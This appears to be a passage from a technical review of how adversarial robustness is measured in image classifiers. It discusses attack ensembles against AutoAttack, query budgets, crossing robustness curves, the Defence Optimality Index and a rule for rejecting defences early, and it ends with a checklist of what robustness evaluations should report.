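AutoAttack's curve is also less exact, because it joins ten points with straight lines and so can overstate or understate robust accuracy between them. The error matters little in ℓ2, where the average scores are more than two points apart, but it could affect some of the ℓ∞ comparisons, in which the averages differ by about 0.3.

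### What more queries add

| Norm | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 99.3 | – |
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 97.8 |
| ℓ2 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 97.1 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.2 |

These are average optimality scores on the held-out models, multiplied by 100. In every norm, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the total improvement came from the step from 4,000 to 8,000 queries. Tripling the budget lowered average robust accuracy at the standard radius by 1.5 points in ℓ1, about 0.5 in ℓ2 and only 0.1 in ℓ∞. For ordinary adversarially trained models, 4,000 queries are therefore nearly enough in ℓ∞, but the larger budgets are worth using in ℓ0 and ℓ1.

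The scores are relative to the pool, so an ensemble's score does not drop when every attack in the pool misses a nearby adversarial example. The pool excludes FAB, Brendel–Bethge, the Carlini–Wagner attack and all gradient-free attacks. Scionis and colleagues say that their ensembles cannot faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack for such cases.

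Building the ensembles also took far more computation than running them. In ℓ∞, the pool has four attack versions with 15 runs each, or up to 60,000 queries per image. For 1,000 images on 17 models, the total is up to about a billion queries, enough to evaluate 85 models on the same number of images with the finished 12,000-query ensemble. Users of the published allocations do not have to repeat this work. Adding an attack requires running only that attack, because the stored results of the others remain valid.

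### When robustness curves cross

One CIFAR-10 model in the collection was trained on ℓ∞ attacks, and another on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. At the standard ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the ℓ∞ model has a robust accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 58.9% for the other model. The order reverses at larger radii, so a ranking at 0.5 would lead someone concerned about larger perturbations to choose the wrong model.

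Scionis and colleagues also ranked all the models with AutoAttack at each of ten radii. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and in ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of this movement matters less than it seems to, because the ranking near radius 0 mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images. At very large radii, most models have accuracy close to zero, so a difference of a few images can move a model several places. In all the ℓ∞ comparisons, they found only one pair whose curves cross beyond the standard radius.

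*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors recognise nearly all of AutoAttack's perturbations at that size. Detectability is separate from the distance to the nearest error, and an attacker who knew about a detector could also try to evade it. But a reader who accepts the objection can look up robust accuracy at a smaller radius if the full curve of accuracy against radius is published, rather than a single figure.

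### Ranking defences over the whole curve

The Defence Optimality Index ranks models without a fixed radius. For each image, Scionis and colleagues take the largest distance measured on any model in the collection. These distances define an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. A model's index is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve.

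Suppose model A has distances 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 on three images, and model B has 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The imaginary model has 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The areas are mean distances, so the index is 1.2/1.4 = 0.86 for A and 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 for B.

Because every model has the same denominator, the index ranks models by mean distance. Adding a model to the collection can change all the values but cannot reverse the order of two models already there. A few images with very large distances can raise the mean enough to lift a model above one that does better at the small radii that matter for a given use. The two CIFAR-10 models with crossing ℓ2 curves have nearly equal index values, 60.4 out of 100 for the model trained on all three norms and 59.5 for the ℓ∞ model, although their curves differ by 11 points at radius 0.5.

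On CIFAR-10, model rankings differ sharply between norms. The model that ranks first in ℓ∞ ranks 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. A model trained on ℓ1 attacks ranks in the top three in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 16th in ℓ∞. On ImageNet, however, three models from one research team rank in the top four under every norm.

The ranking of the models depends little on the query budget. It was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, and the exceptions were a tie and a few small changes. Ranking similar models can therefore take less computation than measuring each one's robustness accurately, as long as the attack overestimates all their distances to a similar degree.

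### Can a cheap test reject a defence?

Scionis and colleagues propose a way to save queries when comparing a new defence with an established rival. The evaluator has already tested the rival with 12,000 queries per image and tests the new defence with only 4,000. More queries can lower the new defence's curve but never raise it. They argue that if the curve from 4,000 queries already lies entirely below the rival's, more queries cannot reverse the order, and the evaluator can reject the new defence.

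This is correct for the two curves that the evaluator would obtain at 12,000 queries each, but it does not settle which model is more robust, because the rival's curve is also an upper bound. Suppose that at some radius the rival's curve is at 50% and the candidate's is at 45%. If the true values are 42% and 44%, the rule rejects the candidate even though it is more robust at that radius. Only more queries on the rival could reveal the mistake.

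The evaluator can be certain only if the candidate's measured curve lies below a certified lower bound for the rival. These bounds are close to zero for most adversarially trained networks, so the evaluator usually has to judge whether the gap between the two measured curves is larger than any error that could remain in the rival's.

In the example that Scionis and colleagues give, the rival is almost certainly more robust than the candidate. At the standard ℓ∞ radius, the rival's measured robust accuracy is 66.7% after 12,000 queries, and the candidate's is 36.0% after 4,000. The true order could be the reverse only if the attacks had missed errors on more than 300 of the rival's 1,000 images. AutoAttack lowered the rival's figure by only 0.2 points, and its ℓ∞ results were within 0.9 points of the 12,000-query ensemble's on all 30 models.

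The rule can reject the wrong model if the rival's gradients are masked. Some of the defences whose evaluations Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues repaired had appeared more than 70 percentage points too robust. Compared with such a rival, every candidate without masked gradients would be rejected after 4,000 queries, and the evaluator would never retest the rival. The rival should therefore first pass the checks for a failed attack, including an attack without gradients. If the gap between the two models is only a point or two, both need more queries.

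The condition is also strict at radius 0, where the curves show accuracy on unaltered images. A candidate with higher accuracy on these images starts above its rival, so the evaluator can reject it only over a stated range of radii. Comparing the areas under the curves avoids this problem, but it could lead the evaluator to reject a model that is better at the radii of interest.

### What an evaluation should report

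*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* as adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and a check that they have converged. It presents AutoAttack as a response to that advice and runs it at several ℓ∞ radii on 1,024 images. AutoAttack provides the diversity, but its settings are the same for every defence, so it cannot take the place of an adaptive attack. For a reader to judge and reuse a measurement, the evaluator should report:

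- the norm, the valid pixel range, whether the images were rounded to 256 levels, and what counted as a success if the model makes random choices;
- the exact model, the number of test images and how the evaluator chose them, and the accuracy on unaltered images;
- each attack's library and version, loss, step sizes, starting points and target classes, since Cinà and colleagues found that small differences in code can change a result drastically;
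- forward and backward passes per image, counted separately, with restarts and all tuning runs included;
- the full robustness curve, robust accuracy at the customary radius, and the number of images on which every attack failed;
- the result of each attack alone as well as the combined result, and how far the combined result fell when the budget last doubled;
- the outcome of at least one attack without gradients and, for a new defence, of an attack designed against it;
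- any certified lower bound, and otherwise a plain statement that the distances and robust accuracies are upper bounds;
- the distance and the adversarial example found for every image, so that the next evaluator can add another attack and keep the smaller distance.
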